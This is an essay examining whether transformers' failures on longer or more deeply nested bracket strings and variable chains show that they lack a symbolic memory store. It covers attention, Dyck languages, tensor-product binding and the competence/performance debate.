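# What failures on longer and more deeply nested inputs show about symbolic memory in transformers

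## Transformers, nested brackets and memory

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as a sentence or a computer program, by moving information between its elements. The design dates from 2017 and underlies most current language models. Transformers often do well on inputs like those in their training data but fail on longer or more deeply nested ones. Some researchers take such failures as evidence that transformers lack the kind of memory an ordinary computer program uses, and rely instead on rules of thumb that happen to fit the training data. Whether that follows depends on how transformers work and on the small artificial tasks, mostly strings of brackets, that researchers use to test them.

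### How a transformer reads a sequence

A transformer takes its input as tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, or single symbols such as a bracket. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a series of layers. Each layer adds its result to the vector at each position, and the running total is called the residual stream. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) describes the residual stream as a communication channel between layers, because later layers can use what earlier layers added. The paper's model is small, with 12 layers and 512 numbers in the residual stream at each position.

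Within a layer, a feed-forward network works on each position separately, and attention carries information from one position to another. Attention computes three vectors from the residual stream at every position: a query, a key and a value. The match between one position's query and another position's key gives a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. The output at the querying position is the average of the values under those weights. Rambaud, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *MapFormers*, a paper on a modified transformer, give the standard formula, which in slightly adapted notation reads:

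$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}}\right)V$$

Each row of Q, K and V belongs to one token, and $d_{\text{key}}$ is the number of entries in a key. If three tokens have scores of 4, 1 and 1 after the division, softmax gives the first about 91% of the weight and the other two about 4.5% each, so the output is close to a copy of the first token's value. If the scores were equal, the output would be the average of the three values. The mechanism can therefore look up a single item or pool many. A layer usually runs several copies of it side by side, called heads.

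Language models add a causal mask so that each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. In the notation of *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the mask adds minus infinity to the score of every later token, which brings its weight to zero. Most transformers also receive a positional encoding, which signals each token's position, because matching queries with keys does not by itself account for order.

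A transformer has a fixed number of layers, however long its input. A 12-layer model performs twelve rounds of attention whether it reads ten tokens or ten thousand, whereas an ordinary program would loop for longer. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) therefore holds the model's size constant as the input size n grows, noting that a large enough model could memorize a table of answers for any one value of n. Its main tests of large language models also switch off written reasoning, so the failures they find are distinct from failures with written reasoning. Each token that a model writes gives it another pass through its layers, and with enough passes a transformer can in theory carry out any computation.

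A transformer also keeps vectors for every token in its input, and attention can go back to any of them, so an early bracket stays available as the input grows. The model may still fail to pick it out from the others. A recurrent network, the older design for sequences, instead reads one token at a time and carries forward a single vector of constant size, which must hold everything it will need later.

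### Stacks and pointers

A stack is a memory that returns the most recently stored unfinished item first. It has two operations: push puts an item on top, and pop takes the top item off. To check a string of brackets with a stack, push every opening bracket and, at every closing bracket, pop the top item and see whether the two are of the same type. The depth at any point is the number of items on the stack. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, illustrate depth with the string `([{}])`, which goes through a stack as follows:

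| Token read | Operation | Stack afterwards (top at right) | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | push `(` | `(` | 1 |
| `[` | push `[` | `( [` | 2 |
| `{` | push `{` | `( [ {` | 3 |
| `}` | pop `{` | `( [` | 2 |
| `]` | pop `[` | `(` | 1 |
| `)` | pop `(` | empty | 0 |

The top of the stack also determines which closing bracket may come next. In an example from *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (2026), the only legal closing bracket after `({[]` is `}`, because `{` is the most recent bracket still open.

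Depth alone does not show whether brackets of different types are correctly nested. Both `([])` and `([)]` run through depths 1, 2, 1, 0, but the second is badly nested. A counter, meaning a memory that holds only the number of open brackets, would hold the same values for both strings and so cannot distinguish them. A counter is enough when there is only one bracket type, so experiments that test for a stack need at least two.

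A pointer is an internal value that gives the location of an item. Wu and colleagues trained their model on short programs in which a variable may hold either a digit or the name of another variable. In one example, the last line is a query for the value of w, and the relevant assignments are w=j, j=k and k=2. Looking up w yields j, which must be looked up in turn. Looking up j yields k, and looking up k yields 2. Wu and colleagues call the number of such steps the referential depth, which is three here. Their programs have 16 assignments and chains of one to four steps, along with distractors such as b=j, which joins the same chain but doesn't affect w. Recency doesn't help to find the relevant line, which may be anywhere earlier in the program, whereas a stack always returns the latest unfinished item.

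### Bracket languages

Computer scientists call the set of all correctly nested strings over k types of bracket the Dyck language Dyck-k, after the mathematician Walther von Dyck. Its nesting has no limit. Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, introduced a version with a ceiling, Dyck-(k,m): the strings of Dyck-k in which at most m brackets are open at any moment. In symbols, the depth after t tokens is

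$$d(w_{1:t})=\text{opening brackets in }w_{1:t}-\text{closing brackets in }w_{1:t}$$

and a string belongs to Dyck-(k,m) if this number never exceeds m. So `([{}])` belongs to Dyck-(3,3) but not to Dyck-(3,2). Hewitt and colleagues had human language in mind. Sentences rarely embed clauses in the middle of other clauses more than three deep, though a verb may stand a long way from its subject.

The depth limit makes the required memory finite. With two bracket types and a maximum depth of 3, there are only 1+2+4+8=15 possible stacks, so a network might memorize them all. But Sharma and colleagues train on Dyck-(20,10), which has 20^10, or about ten trillion, possible stacks at the full depth of 10 alone. Their 10,000 training strings contain around 1.5 million brackets, so a model can't learn from them a table with one entry for each stack.

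Researchers usually pose these languages as a prediction task, in which the network sees the beginning of a string and has to predict which tokens may come next. Any opening bracket is allowed below the depth limit, so predicting opening brackets tests little. Predicting closing brackets is more informative because only one type is correct. Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) therefore score their models on closing brackets in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*.

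### Length, depth and distance

A bracket string can be hard because it is long, because it nests deeply, or because a closing bracket stands far from its opener. Tests often mix these up. Three strings of the same length show how far they can come apart:

| String | Length | Greatest depth | Most tokens between a matching pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| `()()()()()()` | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| `(()()()()())` | 12 | 2 | 10 |
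| `(((((())))))` | 12 | 6 | 10 |

A string that reaches depth d has d brackets open at once, and each needs its own closer, so the string contains at least 2d brackets. The outermost of these pairs encloses at least 2d−2 tokens. Greater depth therefore raises both the minimum length of the string and the minimum distance between its outermost matching brackets. Length and distance can also grow without deep nesting. Pairs laid side by side give a string of any even length at depth 1, and putting one more pair around them gives any distance at depth 2.

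Random sampling makes length and depth increase together again. The mathematical paper *Discrete excursions* recounts the known result that, in a balanced string of 2n brackets drawn uniformly at random, the greatest depth grows in proportion to the square root of n. Strings four times as long will therefore typically be about twice as deep. Anyone who tests on longer random strings without limiting their depth is also testing on deeper ones, and cannot tell from the score alone which change lowered it.

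Distance needs its own bookkeeping, because a good average over many nearby pairs can hide failures on the few distant ones. Hewitt and colleagues measure the probability of the correct closer separately for each number of tokens since the opener, and then average over those numbers. Sharma and colleagues report accuracy on pairs whose closer comes at least 10 positions after the opener. (They call these long-distance pairs. The bare word "distance" in their paper means separation in the tree of nested brackets, which is something else.)

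Length generalization means correct performance on inputs longer than those in training, and depth generalization means correct performance on deeper ones, whether the depth comes from nested brackets or chains of reference. *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (2025) argues that depth is a separate axis and that most work has neglected it in favour of length. Results from a small transformer in *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) support this distinction. After standard training, the model was correct at depths 0 and 1, which were in its training data, but wrong from depth 2 onwards. Training on deeper inputs made it correct up to depth 7 on purely nested strings, but it lost its length generalization. The paper suggests that the training procedure may be the cause, since a quite different architecture showed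 the same trade-off.

### Training short and testing long

The standard experiment trains a model on small inputs, then tests it on larger ones without further training. Altabaa and colleagues train on sizes from 8 to 32 and test up to 256, eight times the longest training input. For each task they train 135 models, one for each combination of three model sizes, nine positional encodings and five random starting points. They count a task as solved at a given size if at least one model scores above 90% at every tested size up to that one.

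That is generous in one way, since one success in 135 is enough. Altabaa and colleagues score bracket tasks strictly, counting a string as right only if the model gets the entire sequence right. A model that makes an independent error on 1% of tokens, whatever the length, would complete about 72% of 32-token strings without a mistake but only about 8% of 256-token strings. The score falls even though the model is no worse at any given token. Interpreting a drop on longer inputs therefore requires knowing what the experimenters counted.

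It also matters whether a test increases length or depth. The cleanest tests of length keep the maximum depth fixed. Yao and colleagues train on Dyck-(8,10) strings of up to 700 tokens and test on ones of 700 to 1,400 tokens. *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence* extends the length much further, from at most 40 tokens in training to 2,560 in testing, on Dyck-(30,5). It reports separately on strings with an unusual shape, a random run of opening brackets followed by a long series of shallow pairs, because a change in shape poses a different challenge from a change in length.

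Isolating the effect of depth requires holding total size constant. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) does this using nested plans, each with 48 subgoals, instead of brackets. To reach a depth of exactly d, the experimenters build a chain of d subgoals, each nested inside the last, and attach the other 48−d at random without exceeding that depth.

Rambaud and colleagues vary length and depth separately, using two types of brackets. They train at length 32 and depth 4, then either lengthen the strings up to fourfold at the same depth or add up to eight levels of nesting at the same length. Depth 12 needs only 24 brackets, so it fits within length 32. The training length and depth also allow matching brackets with up to 30 tokens between them, so the deeper test strings need not involve any distance that was missing from training. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025)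 makes a similar but more informal comparison, lengthening a small language model's context once by adding items at the same level and once by adding levels. Research on both length and depth goes back at least to *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?* (2020), in which Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang found that adding a starting symbol to the input changed how well transformers generalized over each.

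Suppose a transformer closes every bracket correctly up to depth 10 but fails at depth 15. Strings of depth 15 need at least 30 brackets, compared with 20 at depth 10, and their outermost pair encloses at least 28 tokens instead of 18. If the training language was Dyck-(k,10), training also rewarded the model for predicting no opener once ten brackets were open, and each depth-15 string breaks that rule. Experimenters can control for these differences by training on long strings with distant pairs and scoring only the closers. If the model still fails at depth 15, *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models* would attribute the failure to the architecture, on the ground that nested input requires pushing and popping, which transformers lack by design. But a working stack with room for only ten items would also fail at depth 15, so the failure alone does not show whether the model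 uses a stack at depth 10.

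## What would count as a symbolic store inside a transformer

Whether a model that fails at depth 15 was using a stack at depth 10 depends partly on what counts as a stack inside a network. A transformer has no component called a stack, only weights and the vectors it computes with them. The disputed claim covers any symbolic store, meaning an internal memory with discrete contents that a system writes, keeps and reads by the same operation, regardless of what is stored or where. A stack is one example, and variables that a program reaches by following pointers are another.

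The idea of a symbolic store comes from a dispute about brains. In *Memory and the Computational Brain*, C. R. Gallistel and Adam King argue that human and animal cognition needs a memory like a computer's. *Is addressable memory required for spatial cognition?* (Nagle, Stevensen and Ball, 2021) summarizes their proposal as a memory that is read-write, addressable and symbolic. Read-write means that storage is separate from processing and that information comes back unaltered. Addressable means that each item is stored separately under its own address, while "symbolic" is harder to define.

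### Senses of "symbolic"

In *Do Transformers know symbolic rules, and would we know if they did?*, Buder-Gröndahl, Guo and Asokan (2022) review seven meanings that researchers give to the word "symbolic". Some use it for representations that people can read, that a programmer wrote by hand, or that stand for something in the world. Others mean discrete representations, algebra as opposed to arithmetic on particular numbers, or the ability to generalize beyond the training data. The seventh meaning is an architecture with a memory and a separate processor that reads from it and writes to it.

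Most of these criteria are neither necessary nor sufficient. For instance, a symbolic computation could be too complicated for anyone to read, and early neural networks could use discrete representations without being symbolic. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues keep two criteria. The system's memory must be separate from its processor, and its rules must be abstract, meaning that they mention no specific inputs. "Map any input to itself" is abstract and "map a to a and b to b" is specific, though both rules give the same answers when a and b are the only inputs. A system can have a separate memory and still fail to learn abstract rules.

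If we defined "symbolic" by generalization, a model that failed on longer strings would lack symbols by definition, and we would learn nothing about its memory from the failure.

In *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus (2001) is interested in whether a system has variables and operations that apply to any value a variable might take. He puts little weight on whether the system is called symbolic. He counts a system as having symbols if it can represent categories, variables, operations or individuals, and by that standard even the simple networks of the 1980s had them, since the same input unit always stood for "cat". The five conditions below follow his approach and specify what the memory has to do.

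### Five conditions

The first condition is that the contents are discrete, meaning that each stored state belongs to one of a limited number of kinds and small disturbances don't turn one kind into another. This matters here because the bracket on top of a stack is either `(` or `[`, though some theorists allow symbolic computation to be analog. Continuous hardware can store discrete states. Marcus describes a single network unit that feeds its output back into itself. With the right connection strength, an input of 0 drives it to 0, an input of 1 drives it to 1, and an input of 0.5 leaves its state unchanged, so it acts like one bit of computer memory. A transformer has no such loop within a single pass, but its later layers may treat a whole region of vectors as "open square bracket". Attention can also act almost like a switch when one token's score is far above the rest.

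Writing and reading must also be separate steps, with the content surviving in between. Gallistel (2008), in *Learning and Representation*, distinguishes signals, which carry information from place to place, from symbols, which carry it forward in time. His example is an animal that finds its way home by adding each movement to a running total of its earlier movements. The total must stay the same between movements, because if it shrank with time, an animal sitting still would represent itself as getting closer to the nest. A transformer's weights stay fixed while it reads a string, so any record of that string's brackets has to be in the vectors it computes along the way. A layer writes when it adds something to the residual stream at a bracket's position, and a later layer reads when it attends to that position.

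A symbolic store also needs addresses. In *The Coding Question*, Gallistel (2017) distinguishes memories that return an item when given its location from memories that need part of the item as a cue. Computers mostly have the first kind. Neural network models, in his view, have neither that kind of addressing nor a read-write memory. His standard is too strict for the present purpose. To follow w=j in the programs of Wu and colleagues, a model has to address by content, finding the line that begins with j wherever it is. Ordinary programs do something similar when they look up a name in a dictionary. Both kinds of addressing can therefore qualify, as long as the address retrieves one item without mixing in its neighbours.

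Nagle and colleagues doubt that minds need even addressable storage. They modelled how scrub jays choose between trays in which they have hidden food, using an associative memory that spreads all its entries over one shared grid. The memory recalled sufficiently different patterns perfectly but blended similar ones, and the model still chose suitable trays. They were still extending it to birds that learn something new about the food after burying it, but the simpler result shows that a task that seems to need addressable storage may not require it.

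The fourth condition is reuse, meaning that the same operation has to work for every content and in every place. Marcus illustrates it with a network that learns to copy four-digit strings from examples that all end in 0, such as 1010 and 1110. Given 1111, people answer 1111, but the network generally answers 1110. Its training procedure adjusts the connections to each output digit separately, so learning to copy the first three digits doesn't teach it to copy the fourth. An equivalent test for brackets would use a model that closes `(` and `[` correctly at depth 3 but has never seen `{` at that depth. If the model reuses one operation, it should close `{` as well.

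Transformers have part of this by design, because a layer applies the same weights at every position in the sequence. But different layers have different weights, so a model could handle nesting at depth 2 and depth 3, or the first and second steps of a chain of variables, with separate mechanisms in separate layers. Separate mechanisms aren't always necessary, since Wu and colleagues found an attention head that served two successive steps.

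Finally, the model has to use the memory. A researcher may be able to work out the top of the stack from a model's vectors even though the model's answer doesn't depend on that information. A causal intervention tests for this dependence by changing or removing an internal signal to see whether the answer changes. If the researcher replaces the supposed record of `(` with that of `[`, the predicted closer should change from `)` to `]`. Correct answers can't replace this test because, as Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues point out, success at a task that a rule describes shows that the model has the rule only if the model would have failed without it.

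### Tensor products

These conditions don't require anything that looks like computer memory. The best-known alternative is the tensor product of Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*. Each slot in a structure, such as "depth 2", has a vector r called a role, and each possible occupant, such as `[`, has a vector f called a filler. Multiplying every entry of f by every entry of r gives a grid of numbers that records the pairing. The memory S is the sum of the grids for all the pairings:

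$$S=\sum_i f_i r_i^{T}$$

To read slot j, multiply the memory by that slot's role:

$$S\,r_j=f_j\,(r_j\cdot r_j)+\sum_{i\neq j}f_i\,(r_i\cdot r_j)$$

If the roles have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the second term is zero and the result is exactly the filler. If they are not at right angles, the second term mixes in some of the other fillers.

A two-dimensional example shows how such a memory fills up. Depth 1 has the role (1, 0) and stores `(`, and depth 2 has the role (0, 1) and stores `[`. Both read back perfectly. A third role can't be at right angles to both, so depth 3 has the role (0.6, 0.8), and it stores another `(`. Reading depth 2 now gives 1 part `[` to 0.8 parts `(`, which is still right. When depth 4 is added with the role (−0.6, 0.8) and a third `(`, depth 2 reads as 1 part `[` to 1.6 parts `(`, which is wrong. Depth 4 is wrong too, while depths 1 and 3 still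 read correctly.

This gradual decline distinguishes the scheme from a set of registers. Smolensky, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, notes that a network with a separate pool of units for each slot does not degrade until the pools run out, and then saturates completely. A tensor product store meets the conditions while it has room, because adding and multiplying are separate steps, roles serve as addresses, and the same arithmetic works for every filler. So a model whose accuracy falls gradually with depth may still have had a symbolic store.

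Marcus objects that tensor products grow too fast with nesting. For a filler of 10 numbers and a role of 3, he calculates that five levels need 24.3 million units, because he multiplies by both sizes at every level. The procedure he describes adds only a new role at each level, so items at the fifth level need 10×3⁵, or 2,430. That is still exponential growth, but a bracket stack avoids it because it needs only one role for each depth. With 20 bracket types and ten depths, 20×10=200 numbers are enough, and even the small model of Wu and colleagues has 512 at each position.

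*Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026), a conceptual paper, interprets attention in much the same way. Keys act as roles, values act as fillers, and the attention weights perform an approximate read. The approximation is best when the keys are nearly at right angles to each other and attention is concentrated on a few tokens. When roles and fillers interfere, the model confuses one variable with another.

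### Small stacks and counters

A stack with exactly four slots would meet all five conditions, provided the model used it. Its contents are discrete, push writes and pop reads, "top" is the address, and the operations are the same for every bracket. It would run out of room on deeper nesting, as every physical computer does at some depth.

How a full four-item stack fails depends on what it does with a fifth item. Take the openers `([{<(`, which need the closers `)>}])`. If the stack drops its oldest item, it gets the first four closers right and misses the last. If it rejects the new item instead, the first pop returns `<` when it should return `(`, the later pops are also one item ahead, and all five closers are wrong. The same limit therefore gives 80% per-closer accuracy in one case and 0% in the other, while scoring whole strings would give 0% in both.

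A counter has discrete contents and carries them forward, like the running total in Gallistel's navigating animal. Adding 1 is also the same operation at every depth. But a counter has no separate items to fetch, so it fails the condition about addresses and works for only one bracket type. With more types, the count doesn't determine which bracket closes, and a guess would be right half the time with two equally common types and 5% of the time with 20.

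### Retrieval without a stack

A transformer could also match brackets without maintaining a stack. At each closer, attention could retrieve the most recent opener at the current depth. In `([{}])`, the three openers are at depths 1, 2 and 3. When the model reaches `]`, the depth is 2, so attention retrieves the latest opener at depth 2, which is `[`. The model runs a new search at each closer. Closed brackets stay in the context, so attention has to skip them each time.

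This procedure can meet every condition. The opener's type is discrete, one step marks the opener with its depth and another finds it, depth and recency together serve as an address, and the search is the same throughout. A transformer without a stack could therefore still have a symbolic store. Retrieval has its own kind of failure, called an access failure, in which the model answers wrongly because it couldn't reach an item it still held.

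But if the model is searching its own input, the input may be its memory. *Turing on Computation, Memory and Behavior* describes a precedent, the common view that a Turing machine's memory is its tape, which holds the input at the start and is also where the machine does its work.

Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues reached a similar view from an experiment on T5, a transformer that reads one sequence and writes another. They trained it to copy strings made from one set of ten letters and reverse strings made from another, then swapped the sets for testing. T5 still gave the right output for 72% to 75% of strings. In tasks that required a verdict, such as whether a string was a palindrome, the same kind of swap reduced accuracy to 10% or less. They explain the difference by proposing that T5 can return to a different place in the input for each letter it writes, but has only one round of computation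 to give a verdict. The transformer would then be the processor in a larger symbolic system, with the input and output as its memory.

Each copying or reversing problem also began with the word "copy" or "reverse", which the swap left unchanged. The verdict tasks had no such cue, so memory may not explain the whole gap.

If the input counted as the store, every transformer would have a store, even with random weights, and it would always be false to say that a model lacks one. The input does have discrete contents, and each token's position could serve as its address. But the model writes to the input only when it is producing text, and a general way of retrieving the right item has to come from training. The serious version of the claim about transformers is that they lack a general way of writing and retrieving items, even though the tokens are all still there.

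### Lookup tables

A model at the other extreme has memorized what to do. Marcus does not count this as an operation over variables. A list on which 1 means Adam, 2 means Eve, 3 means Cain and 4 means Abel does not determine what 5 means. The case is most instructive when the table is complete, as McDermott requires of the imaginary program he examines in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013).

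With two bracket types and a maximum depth of 4, there are 31 possible stacks. A network could give each stack an arbitrary label and memorize how each legal token changes one label into another. That takes 60 entries: 30 for openers, since 15 of the stacks have room for either type, and 30 for closers, since each non-empty stack has one legal closer. Such a network writes and keeps its current label, and it passes a causal test, because changing the label changes the answer. But it fails on addresses, because no part of the label stands for the second bracket from the bottom, and on reuse, because each of the 60 entries is a separate fact. A cruder table, with one entry for each whole string, would not keep a label at all.

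An intermediate model might have separate rules for depths 2, 3 and 4, each of which works for all bracket types. Its operations would carry over between contents but not between places. Both this model and the complete table rely on fitted heuristics, which are rules that give right answers on the training range because of regularities there, without computing the task's own rule.

### Predicted errors

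The table shows the behavior expected from each mechanism in a model trained to depth 4. These predictions assume several bracket types, closing brackets scored one at a time, and no fault other than the one described.

| Mechanism | Longer strings, depth at most 4 | Deeper strings |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited stack | No errors | No errors |
| Four-slot stack | No errors | Sudden errors from depth 5, on some closers or all |
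| Tensor product store | No errors while it has room for four items | Gradual errors as roles begin to overlap |
| Counter | Wrong types at a constant rate | The same rate, as long as it can hold the number |
| Repeated retrieval | No errors until attention stops singling out the latest opener at the right depth | Errors wherever the marks for new depths are hard to tell apart |
| Table of stacks | No errors | Sudden errors from depth 5 |
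| Table of whole strings | Errors at the first new length | Errors at the first new depth |

The four-slot stack and the table of stacks have the same predictions in both columns. Both are perfect up to depth 4, however long the string. Both fail at depth 5, because the stack has no fifth slot and the table has no entry for a stack that deep. Testing at depth 6 or 20 wouldn't distinguish them either.

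Withholding one stack from within the training range would distinguish a four-slot stack from a lookup table of the stacks seen in training. Suppose the training strings include every stack up to depth 4 except `( ( [ [`. The four-slot stack handles the missing case like any other, because push and pop work the same way whatever the slots contain. The lookup table has no entry for reaching or leaving that stack, so it fails at a depth that appeared thousands of times in training.

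## The argument from failure, premise by premise

The usual experiment withholds nothing from inside the training range. It goes past the edge, and researchers treat success there as a proxy for whether the model has learned the right way to do the task, as Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2024) note in *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?* Getting from a failure to a missing memory takes a longer argument. In its strongest form it goes like this:

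1. A reusable store works the same way at any length or depth within its capacity.
2. The model fails just beyond its training range.
3. Nothing else explains the failure.
4. So the model has no such store.

Much of the argument's appeal comes from its premise that models fail just beyond the range they were trained on. A stack that handles ten open brackets has no obvious reason to fail at eleven, but a rule fitted to strings with at most ten does.

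### The productivity argument

This argument descends from one about people, which philosophers call the productivity argument. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made it in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) against the idea that the mind is at bottom a network of simple connected units. They argued that people could in principle understand any number of sentences if time and memory didn't run out, and that a finite mind can have this capacity only if it builds large representations out of smaller ones, using rules that apply again to their own results. They concluded that the mind must be a symbol system.

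The argument from failure can't simply reverse the inference from unlimited ability to symbols. If unlimited ability requires symbols, then a system without symbols will have limits. But a system with limits may still have symbols, just as a dry day can be cloudy even though rain requires clouds. The argument therefore needs premise 1 to supply the step from having limits to lacking symbols.

Fodor and Pylyshyn also knew that people fail. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland had pointed out that few people can follow sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that the underlying ability is unlimited, but people have limited resources for using it. People often do better with more time, more motivation or a pencil and paper, none of which seems to change what they know about their language. The 1988 paper therefore already contains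 a defence of humans against the argument from failure.

It also gives a reason not to extend the same defence to networks. A longer tape gives a Turing machine more memory without changing its program, but extra units change a network's connections and so produce a different machine. Transformers fall somewhere in between. A longer input gives them more vectors to attend to, much like a longer tape, but adding a layer makes a new model.

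Fodor and Pylyshyn made the productivity argument but then set it aside as "moot", because it requires the reader to grant an unlimited ability that nobody has ever displayed. They based their case instead on systematicity, the claim that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". Much of the recent debate about transformers is also about systematicity, so its conclusions are about which abilities occur together, and memory gets little attention.

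### Who draws such conclusions

In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) retested a small transformer that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had presented in 2023 as an answer to the 1988 paper. The model is given a few examples of an invented language and then translates a new phrase into a row of coloured discs. Some of the invented words mean "repeat the previous item n times". In training, every such rule produced between two and eight discs. The model couldn't learn a rule that produced one disc or a rule that produced nine. Goodale and Mascarenhas conclude that it isn't a systematic learner and depends entirely on its training data.

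Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, examined the same system and concluded more broadly, but provisionally, that neural networks have not yet learned systematic compositional abilities. They found that 179 of 200 validation episodes used combinations of operations that had already appeared in training, so memorization could account for some of the model's successes. According to Zhou and colleagues, Dziri and colleagues propose that transformers match patterns by analogy and never learn the true algorithm. *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models* makes the still stronger claim, discussed earlier, that transformers lack push and pop by design, which covers even models nobody has trained yet.

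Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) take the other side in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* They accept that many standard networks generalize poorly to long sequences. But people also struggle with deeply nested sentences, and linguists attribute this to limits on human memory without concluding that people lack a grammar. Griffiths and colleagues think similar reasoning may apply to at least some network failures.

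### Premise 1 and capacity

Even a system that certainly manipulates symbols may have gaps in what it can do. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa's argument that building representations out of parts doesn't guarantee systematic behavior. His example was a Turing machine with symbols for John, Mary, loves and so on. Goodale and Mascarenhas accept that a symbolic system can have arbitrary gaps, but reply that someone would have to add them deliberately.

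That reply works for a hand-written program, since few programmers would add a line to a stack to reject an eleventh open bracket. It works less well for a model trained on Dyck-(k,10), because that training rewards the rejection, and a learned stack could easily hold only ten brackets. Premise 1 therefore also needs the claim that any store the model had would have room for more than ten, which the phrase "just beyond" implies without stating. Training copies of the model to different depths wouldn't establish this claim. If the limit moved from 10 to 20 when the data did, the result would be equally consistent with a stack that has as many slots as training required and with a set of fitted heuristics.

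Experiments can check directly whether systems with a known stack keep working on deeper inputs. For a model whose memory is unknown, it's safer to test where capacity can't be the problem. Goodale and Mascarenhas did this when they retrained the model without any four-disc rules. It then couldn't reliably apply a rule that called for four discs, though its training included rules for three and for five. Limited capacity can't explain this, because a memory with room for eight discs has room for four. The failure at one disc is informative for the same reason, and Goodale and Mascarenhas use it to reject limited memory as an explanation.

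It also has a rival explanation, though. Every rule in training produced at least two discs, so the model may have learned that all rules do. The failure would then come from a wrong generalization about the task, and would be little evidence of what the model can store.

### Premise 2 and the kind of failure

"Fails beyond its training range" covers results that support different conclusions. A stack that has run out of space could explain a failure on deeper strings, but not one on longer strings of the same depth. In that case, either the model has no stack or it has trouble retrieving what it stored.

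The shape of the decline is just as easy to misread. People find nested sentences harder with each added level of nesting. In *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2025) count this gradual increase as evidence that the grammar is intact and working memory is the limit. They argue that if the grammar banned deep nesting, people would reject the sentences outright, as they reject "John ate apple the", instead of finding them gradually harder.

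Goodale and Mascarenhas interpret a gradual decline the opposite way. Their model's accuracy dropped as the required output grew from two discs to eight, and they connect this with the rarity of longer outputs in training. A gradual decline can therefore be evidence for a memory store if it follows the amount to be remembered, or against one if it follows the frequency of similar examples. Long examples tend to be rare, so Goodale and Mascarenhas separated the two factors by retraining with different mixtures of lengths. When all lengths from two to eight were equally common, the model struggled to generalize at all, which suggests that frequency isn't the whole explanation.

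### Premise 3 and other causes

Most of the dispute is about premise 3. Researchers usually discuss it using Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does on a given occasion. Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that people who compare machines with humans neglect this distinction.

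His examples come from psychology. Babies drop their toys, which could suggest that they don't know things fall. But they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, so they do know, and they drop toys because they have poor control of their hands. The same reasoning can confirm that an ability is missing. A chimpanzee's vocal tract isn't suited to English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. He learned some vocabulary and short phrases but never the grammar. Because his vocal tract couldn't explain this failure, it was much better evidence that he lacked the ability to learn grammar.

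Firestone discusses a comparable case in which nine image-recognition networks performed at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. He considers whether people did better because they had sharper vision, a freer choice of answers or pictures tailored to them, and finds that none of these explains the difference. He allows that some other test might still reveal the ability in the networks. On this approach, researchers never establish premise 3 outright, but they can make it more plausible by ruling out rival explanations one at a time.

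The rival explanations for failure are different for language models than for babies. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, without mentioning knowledge. They then describe what can cause a model to fail even when it has the competence.

Some failures come from how the experimenter sets the task. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people did better than language models on nested sentences. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had been given instructions, training and feedback, while the models got none. With a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on nesting deeper than the people had faced. This is the most relevant of Millière and Rathkopf's cases, because anyone who had applied the four-step argument to the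 original result would have been wrong about those models.

A model may also have too little computation available. One experimental model refines its internal state a variable number of times before it answers. Asked what was too big for the jars in a sentence about making lamps from glow sticks, it favored "jars" after a few rounds and "glow sticks" after more. One mechanism may also interfere with another. A small transformer learning modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) formed a general method but kept giving wrong answers to new problems, because answers it had memorized earlier interfered until further training removed them. If the same can happen with a stack, a model could have a working stack and still close the wrong bracket. Longer and deeper inputs add other possible causes of failure, including too few layers, attention spread over too many tokens, and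 positions that did not occur in training.

To decide whether a faulty search through memory is an outside cause or a fault in the memory, Millière and Rathkopf suggest checking whether the cause lies in the parts that explain the system's successes. If a model matches every bracket and then stops writing too early, the cause lies outside those parts. If attention finds an opening bracket 20 tokens back but misses one 60 tokens back, the fault is not an outside cause by their test, because the same attention produced the right answers at 20 tokens. It is still an access failure, since the opening bracket's vector is there to be read. The memory seems best described as a store with limited reach, which turns the question about premise 3 back into one about capacity.

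### Unlimited excuses

A critic can fairly object that if every failure has some cause other than the lack of a store, no failure could ever count against the hypothesis that the store exists, and the hypothesis is then empty.

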